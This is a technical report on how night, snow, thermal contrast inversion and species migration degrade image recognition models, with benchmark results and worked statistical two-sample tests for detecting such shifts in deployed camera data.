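# Day-night and seasonal distribution shift in image recognition, and whether it can be anticipated before errors occur

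## What night and winter change in a camera image

Image recognition programs identify what a picture shows. Wildlife biologists use them to sort photographs from camera traps (fixed cameras that automatically photograph passing animals), and city authorities use them to count cars. The programs are trained on example pictures from some hours of the day and some months of the year, but they have to work at all hours and in all months. Night, snow and low sun change the pictures, and accuracy can then fall without any visible fault, because the camera still runs and the program still returns answers as usual.

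Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Day-night and seasonal shifts are unusual because much of the change, such as nightfall, is predictable. It is much less clear whether a forecast or a monitoring alarm comes early enough for someone to act before wrong decisions become too frequent.

In this report, a model is a program together with the numbers it has learned, and its training set is the labelled pictures it learned them from. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector draws a box around each object and names it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Developers gradually lower the confidence required for the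 detector to report an object, and at each step they record the share of its reports that are correct and the share of the objects that it has found. Average precision condenses that record into one number per class, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

In *Accelerator-Free Thermal Pose Estimation*, a model trained on thermal images of a single person, all from one sensor, located people with an mAP of 0.984 on test images from the same collection. On two unfamiliar collections, it reached 0.856 and 0.788 zero-shot, meaning without further training. Accuracy can also vary widely from place to place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a pretrained species classifier at 546 camera traps and found accuracy above 90% at 161 of them and between 50 and 80% at another 162.

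### Fewer photons

A camera sensor counts photons, the particles of light. If light of power $P$ falls on a pixel for an exposure time $\tau$, the average count is $N = P\tau/h\nu$, where $h\nu$ is the energy of one photon. Photons arrive at random, so repeated exposures of a motionless scene give counts that scatter around $N$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. This scatter is called shot noise, and according to *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026), neither cooling the sensor nor better electronics removes it. At 10,000 photons per pixel the scatter is 100 photons, or 1% of the signal, while at 100 photons per pixel it is 10 photons, or 10%.

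The electronics add noise of their own. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, put the parts together in a signal-to-noise ratio, which for steady light comes to

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(\phi\eta\,\Delta t)^2}{\phi\eta\,\Delta t + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_d\,\Delta t}$$

Here $\phi$ is the number of photons arriving per second, $\eta$ the fraction that the sensor registers and $\Delta t$ the exposure time. The term $\sigma_r^2$ is readout noise, which enters once per picture however dark the scene is, and $\sigma_d\,\Delta t$ comes from electrons that heat frees in the sensor. By day the first term in the denominator is much larger than the others, and halving the light halves the ratio. In near-darkness readout noise dominates, and halving the light cuts the ratio to a quarter. Image quality therefore falls faster towards the end of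 dusk than at its start, even if the light fades at a constant rate.

A longer exposure reduces noise in a dark scene but increases motion blur. An animal that crosses the picture at 300 pixels a second smears across about 20 pixels in a 66-millisecond exposure and 90 pixels in a 300-millisecond one. A phone's live preview needs at least 15 frames a second, which limits each exposure to 66 milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes a night mode that exposes for more than 300 milliseconds when it measures little movement in the scene. Goyal and colleagues call noise and blur "dual corruptions" because adjusting the exposure to reduce one increases the other. Short exposures keep moving objects such as a running fox sharper, while long ones make still, low-contrast objects such as a resting deer easier to make out.

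Amplifying a short exposure also amplifies its noise. In *Low-light Image Restoration with Short- and Long-exposure Raw Pairs* (2020), a short exposure amplified to match the brightness of one 30 times as long had 30 times the noise variance of the longer one. *ELVIS* (2025), a work on dark video, lists horizontal or vertical bands among the camera-specific defects that high amplification brings out. It leaves out artefacts from compression and built-in noise removal because every manufacturer processes pictures differently. Two makes of camera in the same place can therefore produce rather different night images.

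Night scenes under artificial light are unevenly lit as well as dim. Headlights push some pixels to their maximum value, where they lose all detail, and if the camera's automatic exposure responds to the headlights, the rest of the scene becomes even darker. A low sun in front of the camera has much the same effect, and a low sun to the side casts long shadows whose outlines may be stronger than those of the objects.

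### Infrared lamps and heat images

Many surveillance cameras and camera traps switch from visible light to near-infrared at dusk, often using a built-in lamp. The camera maker Axis gives the near-infrared range as about 0.7 to 1.4 micrometres, just beyond what the eye can see. The image is grey, so a model can no longer use colour cues. When the camera uses a lamp, nearby objects are bright and the background is dark. The switch happens from one frame to the next, even though daylight fades over an hour or so.

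Thermal cameras record the radiation that objects emit, commonly at 8 to 14 micrometres, so they need no light and work well at night. In *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023), the colour camera was better for detecting pedestrians by day and the thermal camera was better at night. But thermal images depend on temperature, so they also change with the time of day and the season.

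An object stands out in a heat image only if its effective temperature differs from that of its background. Effective temperature combines true temperature with emissivity, a measure of how well a surface radiates. Grass, metal and tree trunks warm and cool at different rates, so their temperature curves cross during the day, and at each crossing the contrast between them disappears. For *Comparison of the Inversion Periods for Polarimetric and Conventional Long-wave IR (LWIR)*, Felton, Gurton and colleagues (2009) recorded thermal images of two parked military vehicles from about half a kilometre away, every ten minutes from 12 to 15 May 2009. The sun rose at about 05:00 and set at about 20:00. On 13 May one vehicle lost its contrast with the grass at 07:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and with the trees behind it at 08:00 and 21:00. The times of sunrise and sunset are therefore only a rough guide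 to when contrast disappears, because the hour also depends on what is behind the target.

The same effect occurs with people. Core body temperature stays near 310 kelvin (37 °C), but according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), heavy clothing or a warm surface behind a person can remove the contrast, so that the detector misses them. Once the temperatures have crossed, the contrast returns with the opposite sign. For *The Effect of a Diverse Dataset for Transfer Learning in Thermal Person*, Huda, Hansen and colleagues (2020) recorded ten Danish sports fields for two weeks each between January and April, and found players hotter than the ground, colder than it and equal to it. Shade left patches of cold turf, and lying snow reflected and emitted heat differently from the ground around it. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) followed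 one harbour front in Aalborg across eight months, with mean temperatures from about −0.5 °C in February to 17 °C in August, and show that people and background swap light and dark between seasons. A detector trained only on images of bright people on dark ground has therefore learned a pattern that holds for only part of the year.

### Snow and migration at one camera

The background in a camera trap's images of a northern forest is mostly green in spring and white in winter. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (Rivas, Guim and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example for a fixed camera in the wild. When the leaves fall, trunks and sky become visible. Cropping the image to the animal removes only part of this change. Jeon and colleagues cropped each image to the detected animal but enlarged the crop by half to keep some context, so snow would still appear in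 the images given to the classifier. The animals photographed also change, as some species leave the area and others arrive.

Let $X$ be an image and $Y$ its correct species label. $P(X)$ describes how often each kind of image occurs, $P(Y)$ how often each species occurs, and $P(Y|X)$ the probability of each species given the image. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ differs between training and use.

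Snow behind a fox is a covariate shift. The distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, but the correct label for a given image does not, so $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. A model can still fail because it learned $P(Y|X)$ only approximately, and only for the kinds of image it was trained on. Migration is a label shift because it changes how common each species is, $P(Y)$, but not how each species looks, $P(X|Y)$.

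Label shift can change the best answer for an image even when neither species looks any different. Suppose a blurred grey outline turns up in 20% of deer pictures and 60% of reindeer pictures. If nine animals in ten are deer, the probability that the outline is a reindeer is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. After a migration that leaves three deer to seven reindeer, the probability is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06), or about 88%. This hardly affects clear pictures, but night pictures are often unclear, so darkness increases the errors that a migration causes.

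Jeon and colleagues measure how fast the mix of species at a camera changes. They divide each camera's record into intervals of 30 days (longer where images are scarce), add up the absolute changes in every species' share from one interval to the next, and average the sums. The result lies between 0 and 2, and half of it is the fraction of pictures that would have to change species, on average, to turn one interval's mix into the next. One of their example cameras scores 0.1166, or about 6 pictures in 100, and another scores 0.7712, or about 39 in 100.

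The remaining possibility is that the relation between image and label changes, so that the same input should get a different label. *OEBench* (2023), a study of real-world data streams, gives an example from air-quality measurements in Beijing, where the boundary between the classes differs between March and July, probably because of the weather. Ordinary photographs are less prone to this, since a clear picture of a fox should be labelled "fox" in any month. But it can happen when the image lacks information needed to choose the label. A pale patch in an uncalibrated heat image may be a person in February and sun-warmed paving in August, and the grey value alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The textbook name for a changed relation is "concept drift", but the field uses the term loosely. Rivas and colleagues and Nikolov and colleagues both apply it to almost any change over time, including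 snow.

All these shifts are relative to the training set, so nightfall is a shift only when the training set lacks night images. Rivas and colleagues argue that a model trained only on daytime pictures may struggle after dark, whereas a sufficiently large model trained on examples from the whole day undergoes no drift at nightfall. They support this with reasoning rather than measurements, but the logic holds.

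### What the calendar fixes

Anyone who knows a camera's position can compute its sunrise, sunset and day length years ahead. The same calculation gives the time when the light fades and, almost as reliably, when the camera switches to infrared. Leaf fall and migration recur every year, but their dates vary. The first snow and the first fog depend on the weather, so they can be forecast a few days ahead at best. An infrared lamp can fail at any time, and the failure is hard to notice because a run of black frames leaves the same empty record as a run of nights without animals.

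A change can be predictable without being gradual. The switch to infrared is abrupt but quite predictable, whereas a lamp may age slowly and still surprise everyone. Images and labels can also change at different times. In the flight records that *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) analyses, the inputs changed in a weekly cycle for the first two weeks, but the share of punctual flights did not follow it. At the forest camera, the snow can arrive weeks before or after the animals move, so a date that predicts one is a poor guide to the other.

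### Three meanings of "anticipate"

Claims to anticipate a shift vary in strength. The strongest is a forecast, made before the images change. Lindamae Peck attempted this for infrared intrusion alarms. She used a field experiment on how the heat radiation of grass and snow varies over the day and the year to draw up guidelines for anticipating when such an alarm is prone to false detections. A weaker claim is early detection, in which a monitor detects that the images have changed while the model still performs well. The weakest is detection after errors have occurred. Rivas and colleagues describe systems that periodically check the smaller model at the camera against a larger one and start retraining once accuracy has dropped below a threshold. This is sound maintenance, but it doesn't prevent the errors that trigger it.

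Lead time makes the difference measurable. It is the time between a forecast or alarm and the moment the error rate passes the tolerated limit. An invented evening shows the three moments that matter:

```
19:40              20:00                         20:30
  |------------------|-----------------------------|------>
shift begins       alarm                  error limit passed

  <- detection delay -><-------- lead time -------->
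       20 min                     30 min
```

With $t_s$ for the start of the shift, $t_a$ for the alarm and $t_e$ for the moment the limit is passed, the lead time is

$$L = t_e - t_a = (t_e - t_s) - (t_a - t_s)$$

The second bracket is the detection delay, which a better monitor can shorten. The first bracket depends on the shift and the model, and no monitor can lengthen it. If a lamp fails and the error rate jumps at once, $t_e - t_s$ is practically zero, and even a perfect detector provides no lead time. Only a forecast can place $t_a$ before $t_s$. A shift that never pushes errors over the limit has no $t_e$, and an alarm about it wastes attention. Finding $t_e$ requires correct labels, which may come weeks later at a camera trap, so the lead time is often known only in hindsight.

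A warning is useful only if $L$ exceeds the time needed to act. Thirty minutes is enough to switch to a night model that is already ready, but not to send someone into the forest with a new lamp, let alone to collect winter pictures, label them and retrain. Retraining needs weeks of warning, which only the calendar can give, and the pictures have to come from an earlier winter. These may even work better than recent pictures because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, seasons recur, so the coming interval can resemble an older one more than the one just past.

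## How much recognition worsens at night and across seasons

How much warning an operator needs depends partly on how far accuracy falls when the images change. Researchers have decent measurements for night driving because BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road pictures, records the weather and time of day for each picture.

### Training with and without night pictures

Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used BDD100K to measure how a lack of night pictures in training affects detection at night. Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, to find ten kinds of object, including cars, people and traffic lights. It was trained on five sets of 40,000 pictures, each with more night pictures and fewer day pictures than the last, and every version was tested only on night pictures. The scores are mAP in percent, with a required overlap of 0.5.

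| Day pictures | Night pictures | mAP at night | mAP at night with translated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

The first 5,000 night pictures raised the score by 10.1 points, and the next 15,000 added 3.6. A team with no night data would therefore get most of the benefit from a fairly small collection. Xu used the same random seed throughout, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

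The last column shows Xu's remedy, which uses CycleGAN, a program that learns to repaint day pictures as night pictures without matching pairs. The repainted pictures can keep the boxes of the originals, so nobody has to label them again. They added 6.1 points where the training set had no real night pictures, and 0.2 where half of it was real night pictures. But Xu had trained CycleGAN on 4,386 real night pictures, so the method still requires collecting night pictures, even though they don't need labels. Some of its output also had green noise in the sky. In *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), some other translation programs left BDD100K detectors less accurate at night than training on day pictures alone. Such programs can paint in lights that were never there, and the detector then learns from false examples.

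Xu also ran a two-sample test on 1,000 pictures from each set at a time. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution, averaged 0.03 for the original day pictures against the night pictures. With translated pictures in the training set, it rose to 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that the sets had become more alike, which is plausible. But a p-value also depends on sample size, and a larger sample might have brought it below 0.05 again.

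Xu reports no daytime scores, so the table can't show how far the best mix still falls short of daytime accuracy, or whether the detector got worse by day with fewer day pictures in its training set. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) gives both day and night scores for BDD100K and for a collection of camera-trap pictures. Its table headings and its discussion assign the numbers to different collections, and the numbers fit the discussion better. On that reading, a BDD100K detector trained only on day pictures scored 0.526 by day and 0.354 at night. Adding night pictures to the training set changed the scores to 0.517 and 0.411, which closed about a third of the gap. The camera-trap model scored 0.711 by day and 0.073 at night, and adding night pictures raised its night score to 0.445. On either reading, adding night pictures lowered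 the daytime score by less than 0.02.

### One camera through the day

Accuracy can also vary considerably during the day. In *Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning*, Paul, Sankaradas and colleagues (2021) ran face and person detectors on video from fixed cameras outside airports and baseball stadiums. Across four two-hour periods between 8 am and 8 pm, average mAP varied by up to 40% for faces and up to 38% for people, even though the cameras adjusted exposure, focus and white balance automatically. Changes in light may not explain all of this variation, since the crowd outside a stadium also changes during the day. The detectors are also several years old, and accuracy may vary less with current ones.

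A camera's brightness, contrast, colour saturation and sharpness usually stay at the manufacturer's values. To test whether this matters, Paul and colleagues had two people walk to two parked cars, drive a loop, park and walk back, and repeated the scene under 26 camera settings. Over 1,300 frames, the best setting gave 1,890 more correct car detections and 96 more correct person detections than the manufacturer's values. The best setting also changed with the time of day. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best brightness was 80 at dawn, 30 in the morning and 90 in the evening.

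They then built CamTuner, a program that learns by trial and error which camera adjustments help. Live video has no correct labels, so a small network estimates how well the detector is doing. In tests with simulated times of day, CamTuner improved mAP by an average of 8.63% for face detection and 7.25% for person detection. Paul and colleagues also mounted a tuned and an untuned camera side by side at a company car park. In a five-minute evening sample, the tuned camera produced 146 more person detections, an increase of 15.9%. In a morning sample, it produced only three more, an increase of 2.2%.

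A simpler scheme that searched for new camera settings once an hour gained less than 1%. Either the hourly schedule or the way the scheme chose settings could explain the small gain. It picked those that scored best on a measure of how good a picture looks to people, which may not be the best settings for a detector.

### Large pretrained models at night and in snow

The detectors discussed so far are small or old. We can reasonably hope that recent large vision models, pretrained on huge image collections, handle darkness and snow without special preparation.

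The usual benchmark for this is ACDC. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, collected 4,006 street pictures in Switzerland, about a thousand each from fog, rain, snow and night. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes such as road, sky or person. For each class, the score is the intersection over union

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

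where $TP$ counts the pixels that the model correctly gave to the class, $FP$ those it wrongly gave to it and $FN$ those it missed. The mean over the classes is the mIoU, here in percent.

The models in the next table were trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images taken in clear weather. The figures for SET come from *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025), and the rest come from *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which introduces the SIFR method.

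| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021), older network | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
| Rein (2024), large pretrained model | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| SET (2024), large pretrained model | 80.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| SIFR (2026), two large pretrained models | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

The pretrained models more than doubled the older network's night score. From Rein to SIFR, however, the night score rose by only 2 points, compared with almost 5 for snow. As a rough guide to daylight performance, SIFR scored 78.5 on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of mostly normal daytime street scenes. Its snow score is within a few points of that, but its night score is about 20 points lower than on Mapillary.

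Large pretrained models have not closed the gap at night. It is harder to say whether scale could close it, because the table doesn't compare different sizes of the same model. The newer methods differ from RobustNet in design and pretraining data as well as size.

Pictures from the target conditions help, even without labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, used unlabelled ACDC pictures to adapt a model built on DINOv3, a recent pretrained model, and reached 75.7 across all four conditions. Their method's gains came mainly from fog and snow, and they suspect it is less effective in severe darkness. For object detection, *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) used a large pretrained model as the teacher of a smaller detector and scored 9.2 points higher on BDD100K night pictures than an earlier adaptation method, but it reports no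 daytime score for comparison.

Networks trained on labelled night pictures still do worse at night than in other conditions. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports that HRNet-W48, trained on ACDC's labels, scored 65.3 at night and between 74.7 and 77.7 in the other conditions. The paper's own network, trained on the same labels, scored 64.6 at night and between 74.0 and 78.6 elsewhere. Both beat SIFR at night, although neither uses a very large pretrained model and ACDC's training set has only 400 night pictures. A team with a fixed budget may well gain more from a few hundred labelled night pictures than from a bigger model.

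### Where the errors come from

The obvious cause is lost detail. Leta and colleagues attribute the low night scores to dim light, sensor noise, uneven artificial lighting and the compression of a wide range of brightness into a narrow one. They add that night scenes contain little fine detail to recover. Their results by class fit this explanation. In their small networks, people scored about 70 in snow but only about 40 at night, while road scored about 92 in snow and 94 at night. A road is large and lit by the headlights, while a person in a dark coat may cover only a few dim pixels.

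Models also rely on backgrounds, though the evidence for this is thinner. Li and colleagues note that road, pavement and sky have no distinctive shape, so a model has to identify them by texture, which snow covers and darkness hides. Snowy pavement then looks like open ground, and night sky looks like trees. Their method altered only such surfaces during training, but scores for trucks, trains and buses also rose. They suggest that the surroundings may help a model recognise a vehicle. If so, snow on the road could make a bus harder to recognise even when the bus is clearly visible.

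Training sets often contain too few night examples, or too few of the right kind. Sakaridis and colleagues note that 40% of BDD100K's object-detection pictures show night scenes, but only 3% of its segmentation pictures do (345 pictures). Some combinations of night and weather are rarer still. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts 22,884 training pictures of clear nights in BDD100K, 2,249 of snowy nights and 67 of foggy ones. A detector trained on all of them gets many examples of night and of daytime weather, but very few of fog at night. Examples from other conditions can make up for some of this. Leta and colleagues found that networks trained on night and three other conditions scored up to 12 points higher at night than networks trained on night pictures alone.

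The remaining cause is a change in how often each class appears, which can lower a score even if the detector recognises each object as well as before. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and makes 10 false reports per 100 pictures, day or night. If 100 daytime pictures contain 100 pedestrians, 80 of its 90 reports are correct, or 89%. If 100 night pictures contain 10 pedestrians, only 8 of its 18 reports are correct, or 44%. Average precision falls as a result, and the operator trusts the reports less.

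### Unfamiliar and uninformative images

Training can repair some of these errors and not others. An unfamiliar image still shows what is there but looks unlike the training images. An uninformative image no longer holds enough to decide the label. The best possible classifier picks the most probable label for each image, so its error rate at night is

$$R^*_{\text{night}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \max_y P(y\,|\,X)\,\right]$$

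where the average runs over night images. More training can bring a model down towards $R^*_{\text{night}}$ but never below it. The grey outline from the previous section, which is a reindeer with a probability of 25% and otherwise a deer, is a small example. The best answer is "deer", and it is wrong one time in four however many pictures the model has learned from.

Pedestrian detection seems to worsen at night because detectors have had too little training on night pictures. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) measures the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, averaged over several permitted levels of false detections. The detector Pedestron missed 14% by day and 20% at night. After further training on real night pictures, it missed 14% at night.

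Fog allows a cleaner test, because programmers can add it to an existing picture. Leta and colleagues used a version of Cityscapes with computed fog, which changes the visibility but leaves the scene and the correct labels the same. A standard network, BiSeNetV2, scored 69.1 in clear air and 54.2 in dense fog. Their modified version, which also learns to reconstruct the clear picture during training, fell only from 76.7 to 74.2, so the foggy pictures must have contained nearly all the information needed. Yet a widened standard network trained on the same foggy pictures still lost 13.5 points. Training a model on the new condition is therefore not always enough, and how it learns from the pictures also matters.

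ACDC provides direct evidence that some parts of a picture contain too little information to identify what they show. Its annotators first labelled each picture on its own and left blank every pixel they could not assign with certainty. They then filled in or corrected what they could, using a clear daytime picture of the same place and the video around the frame. Sakaridis and colleagues call the pixels whose label changed "invalid" and describe their content as indiscernible. A model given only the dark picture has to guess these pixels from context, so low confidence is the useful output there, and Sakaridis and colleagues designed an additional score that rewards it.

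Differences in annotation may also help explain why training removed the night gap for pedestrians but not for ACDC. If annotators work from night images alone, they won't label pedestrians they can't see, and missing those pedestrians won't count against a detector. The equal miss rates by day and night would then hold only for visible pedestrians. ACDC includes many invisible regions in its scoring, so its night scores should be lower.

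How much information an image holds depends on the camera as well as the scene. CamTuner adjusts settings that act after light has reached the sensor and cannot add photons, so the extra people detected with it in the evening were already in the sensor's data. If adjusting the settings is not enough, the missing information has to come from another source, such as a lamp, a longer exposure, a thermal camera or earlier frames of the same video, and an operator who expects dark, uninformative images cannot supply it by retraining the model beforehand.

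### What the comparisons confound

Except for the computed fog, almost none of these comparisons changes only the light or the weather. Leta and colleagues explain that nobody can photograph the same moving traffic at the same moment in both clear and bad weather. Night pictures come from different streets, with different traffic and fewer people. In the BDD100K breakdown in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, daytime pictures of residential streets meet the minimum numbers of pictures and people needed to test person detection, but night pictures do not. The difference between day and night scores therefore combines the effect of darkness with the effects of everything else that changes after sunset.

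Averages over classes can also mislead when the day and night evaluations cover different classes. *WorkIng* (2026), a collection of highway roadworks scenes, leaves buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of its night evaluation because there are too few of them, and warns against comparing its day and night scores directly. If a detector scores 0.8 on cars, 0.7 on trucks and 0.3 on pedestrians, its mAP is 0.6. Leaving out pedestrians raises the mAP to 0.75 without any improvement in the detector.

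Camera position is a confound in ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so only the night pictures were taken without glass in the way. They also kept only the stretches where the bad conditions were intense, which makes the test hard but probably overstates how much recognition worsens on an average winter drive.

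Driving benchmarks are also better evidence about night than about winter as a whole, because snow is only one part of the season. ACDC's snow pictures provide little evidence about the effects of bare trees, low sun or a change in the animals at a camera trap. Recordings of one place over many months, like those from the Aalborg harbour front, or records from many wildlife cameras, like the 546 that Jeon and colleagues studied, are closer to the range of conditions a fixed camera records in a year.

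## Testing whether a batch of images has changed

A camera in use supplies no correct labels, so its operator can't measure accuracy directly but can check whether recent images look like earlier ones. The usual tool is a two-sample test, a statistical method for checking whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of running such tests on images, and monitoring programs still use similar methods.

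The operator stores a reference set, ideally images from a period when the model worked well. A program reduces each image in the reference set and in a new batch to a few numbers, then computes a distance between the two sets of numbers. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm. The threshold depends on the false alarm rate that the operator accepts. At a rate of 5%, the distance between two samples from the same distribution would exceed the threshold one time in twenty.

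### Reducing an image to a few numbers

Even a small picture contains thousands of pixel values, and two-sample tests become weaker as the number of values per image grows, so it helps to reduce each image to fewer values first. The simplest reduction is average brightness, which shows nightfall clearly but not which animals are in the picture. A richer one uses network features, the numbers a neural network computes just before its final decision. A third uses the model's outputs, the probabilities it gives to each class.

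Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on a classifier's outputs worked best overall. With 50 new images, these tests detected 47% of the shifts they tried, while tests on raw pixels detected 26%. This is convenient, because anyone who runs a classifier already has its outputs.

Every reduction discards some information, however, and the choice of what to discard affects how early the test can give a warning. If a classifier still recognises foxes in snow with its usual confidence, its outputs barely change and a test on them raises no alarm. This avoids a needless alarm, but the test may detect a shift only once the model's recognition has begun to worsen. Brightness changes with the first snowfall, whether or not the snow affects recognition. An operator who wants the earliest warning should probably monitor brightness or features as well as outputs, and accept more alarms about harmless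 changes.

### Three ways to measure the difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per image. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the share of reference images with a value of at most $z$, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ the same share for the new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$Z = \sup_z \left| F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

Take six reference images and six new ones, with these invented values for average brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

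| Set | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Reference | 115, 120, 130, 135, 140, 150 |
| New | 80, 85, 90, 100, 105, 125 |

Five of the six new images are darker than 110, and none of the reference images are, so $Z = 5/6$. If both sets came from the same distribution, every way of dividing the twelve values into two groups of six would be equally likely. Of the 924 ways, 24 give a gap of at least 5/6. The p-value is therefore 24/924, or 0.026, which is below 0.05, so the program raises an alarm.

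A classifier for 20 species gives 20 numbers per image, and the program has to test each number separately. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less, it uses the Bonferroni correction, raising an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. With six old and six new images, a p-value that low requires all the new values to be above all the old ones, or all below them (2/924, or 0.0022).

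The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, handles all the numbers at once. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between the two sets' averages that any function from a certain family can produce. In practice, a program computes it from a kernel, a measure of how similar two images are. A common choice is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

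which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The width $w$ is often the median distance between all the images. For $m$ reference images $x_i$ and $n$ new images $y_j$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

*A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) explains that the first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between samples. In the example, the median distance is 25. The average similarity is 0.79 within the reference set, 0.71 within the new set and 0.43 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.79 + 0.71 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.64. Only 6 of the 924 divisions give a value that large, so the p-value is 0.006. This is lower than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov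 p-value because that test uses only the order of the values, while MMD also uses how far apart they are.

With larger samples, a program can't try every division, so it tries perhaps a hundred random ones. The number of image pairs also grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on at most 1,000 new images. They were surprised to find that separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. Xu used MMD for the comparison of day and night road pictures described earlier.

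The third approach, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The test labels the reference images 0 and the new images 1, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on $n$ held-out images has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $1/(4n)$.

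This test needs more images than the others. In the example, a program that trains on six of the twelve images has only six left for testing. If the classifier gets all six right, the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. With one mistake it is 7/64, or 0.11, which is too high for the program to raise an alarm. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes the test's weakness to these two features: the images used for training can't count towards the result, and accuracy changes in steps.

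Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the probability of detecting a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \epsilon$ and the false alarm rate is $\alpha$, that probability is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that slight fog on the lens lets a classifier tell old from new 60% of the time. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detects the fog with a probability of 22% from 20 held-out images, 64% from 100 and 99% from 400.

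The classifier does give a clue to the cause, because the operator can look at the images it most confidently classified as new and see snow, or a cobweb over the lens. Rabanser and colleagues used this method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after a test detected a difference between its training and test images. Many of the images the classifier singled out were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The difference was real but didn't reduce accuracy, and a two-sample test alone can't tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

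### How many images, and how long they take

Rabanser and colleagues altered MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, and removing some images of one class. They counted how often each test detected the change. The table gives the detection rates for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on model outputs, and how long a camera trap would take to collect the images at 200 a month. That rate is realistic for a quiet site, because Jeon and colleagues merged any 30-day interval with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one.

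| New images | Waiting time at 200 a month | All shifts | Large shifts | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 days | 19% | 32% | 0% |
| 20 | 3 days | 28% | 54% | 0% |
| 50 | 7.5 days | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| 100 | 15 days | 47% | 82% | 14% |
| 500 | 75 days | 65% | 92% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 70% | 96% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 79% | 100% | 54% |

Waiting for more images seems to help at first and then hardly at all. Going from 20 images to 50 takes four and a half days and raises the detection rate for large shifts from 54% to 78%. Collecting another 50 takes a further week and adds four percentage points. These percentages are rough because they come from five random splits of the data, and adding artificial noise to images of digits only loosely approximates nightfall.

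A change in the mix of classes is much harder to detect. When some images of one class disappeared, as they might when a species migrates, the same test detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% of the time with 1,000. A camera trap would need five months to collect 1,000 images, and the animals might have returned by then.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested more recent software, also with small windows, in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and used two other collections as the shifted data. One classifier, ResNet-18, was 98.2% accurate on the original collection and 84.4% accurate on one of the others. They then ran tests from two monitoring programs, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on the network features of 16, 32 or 64 images at a time.

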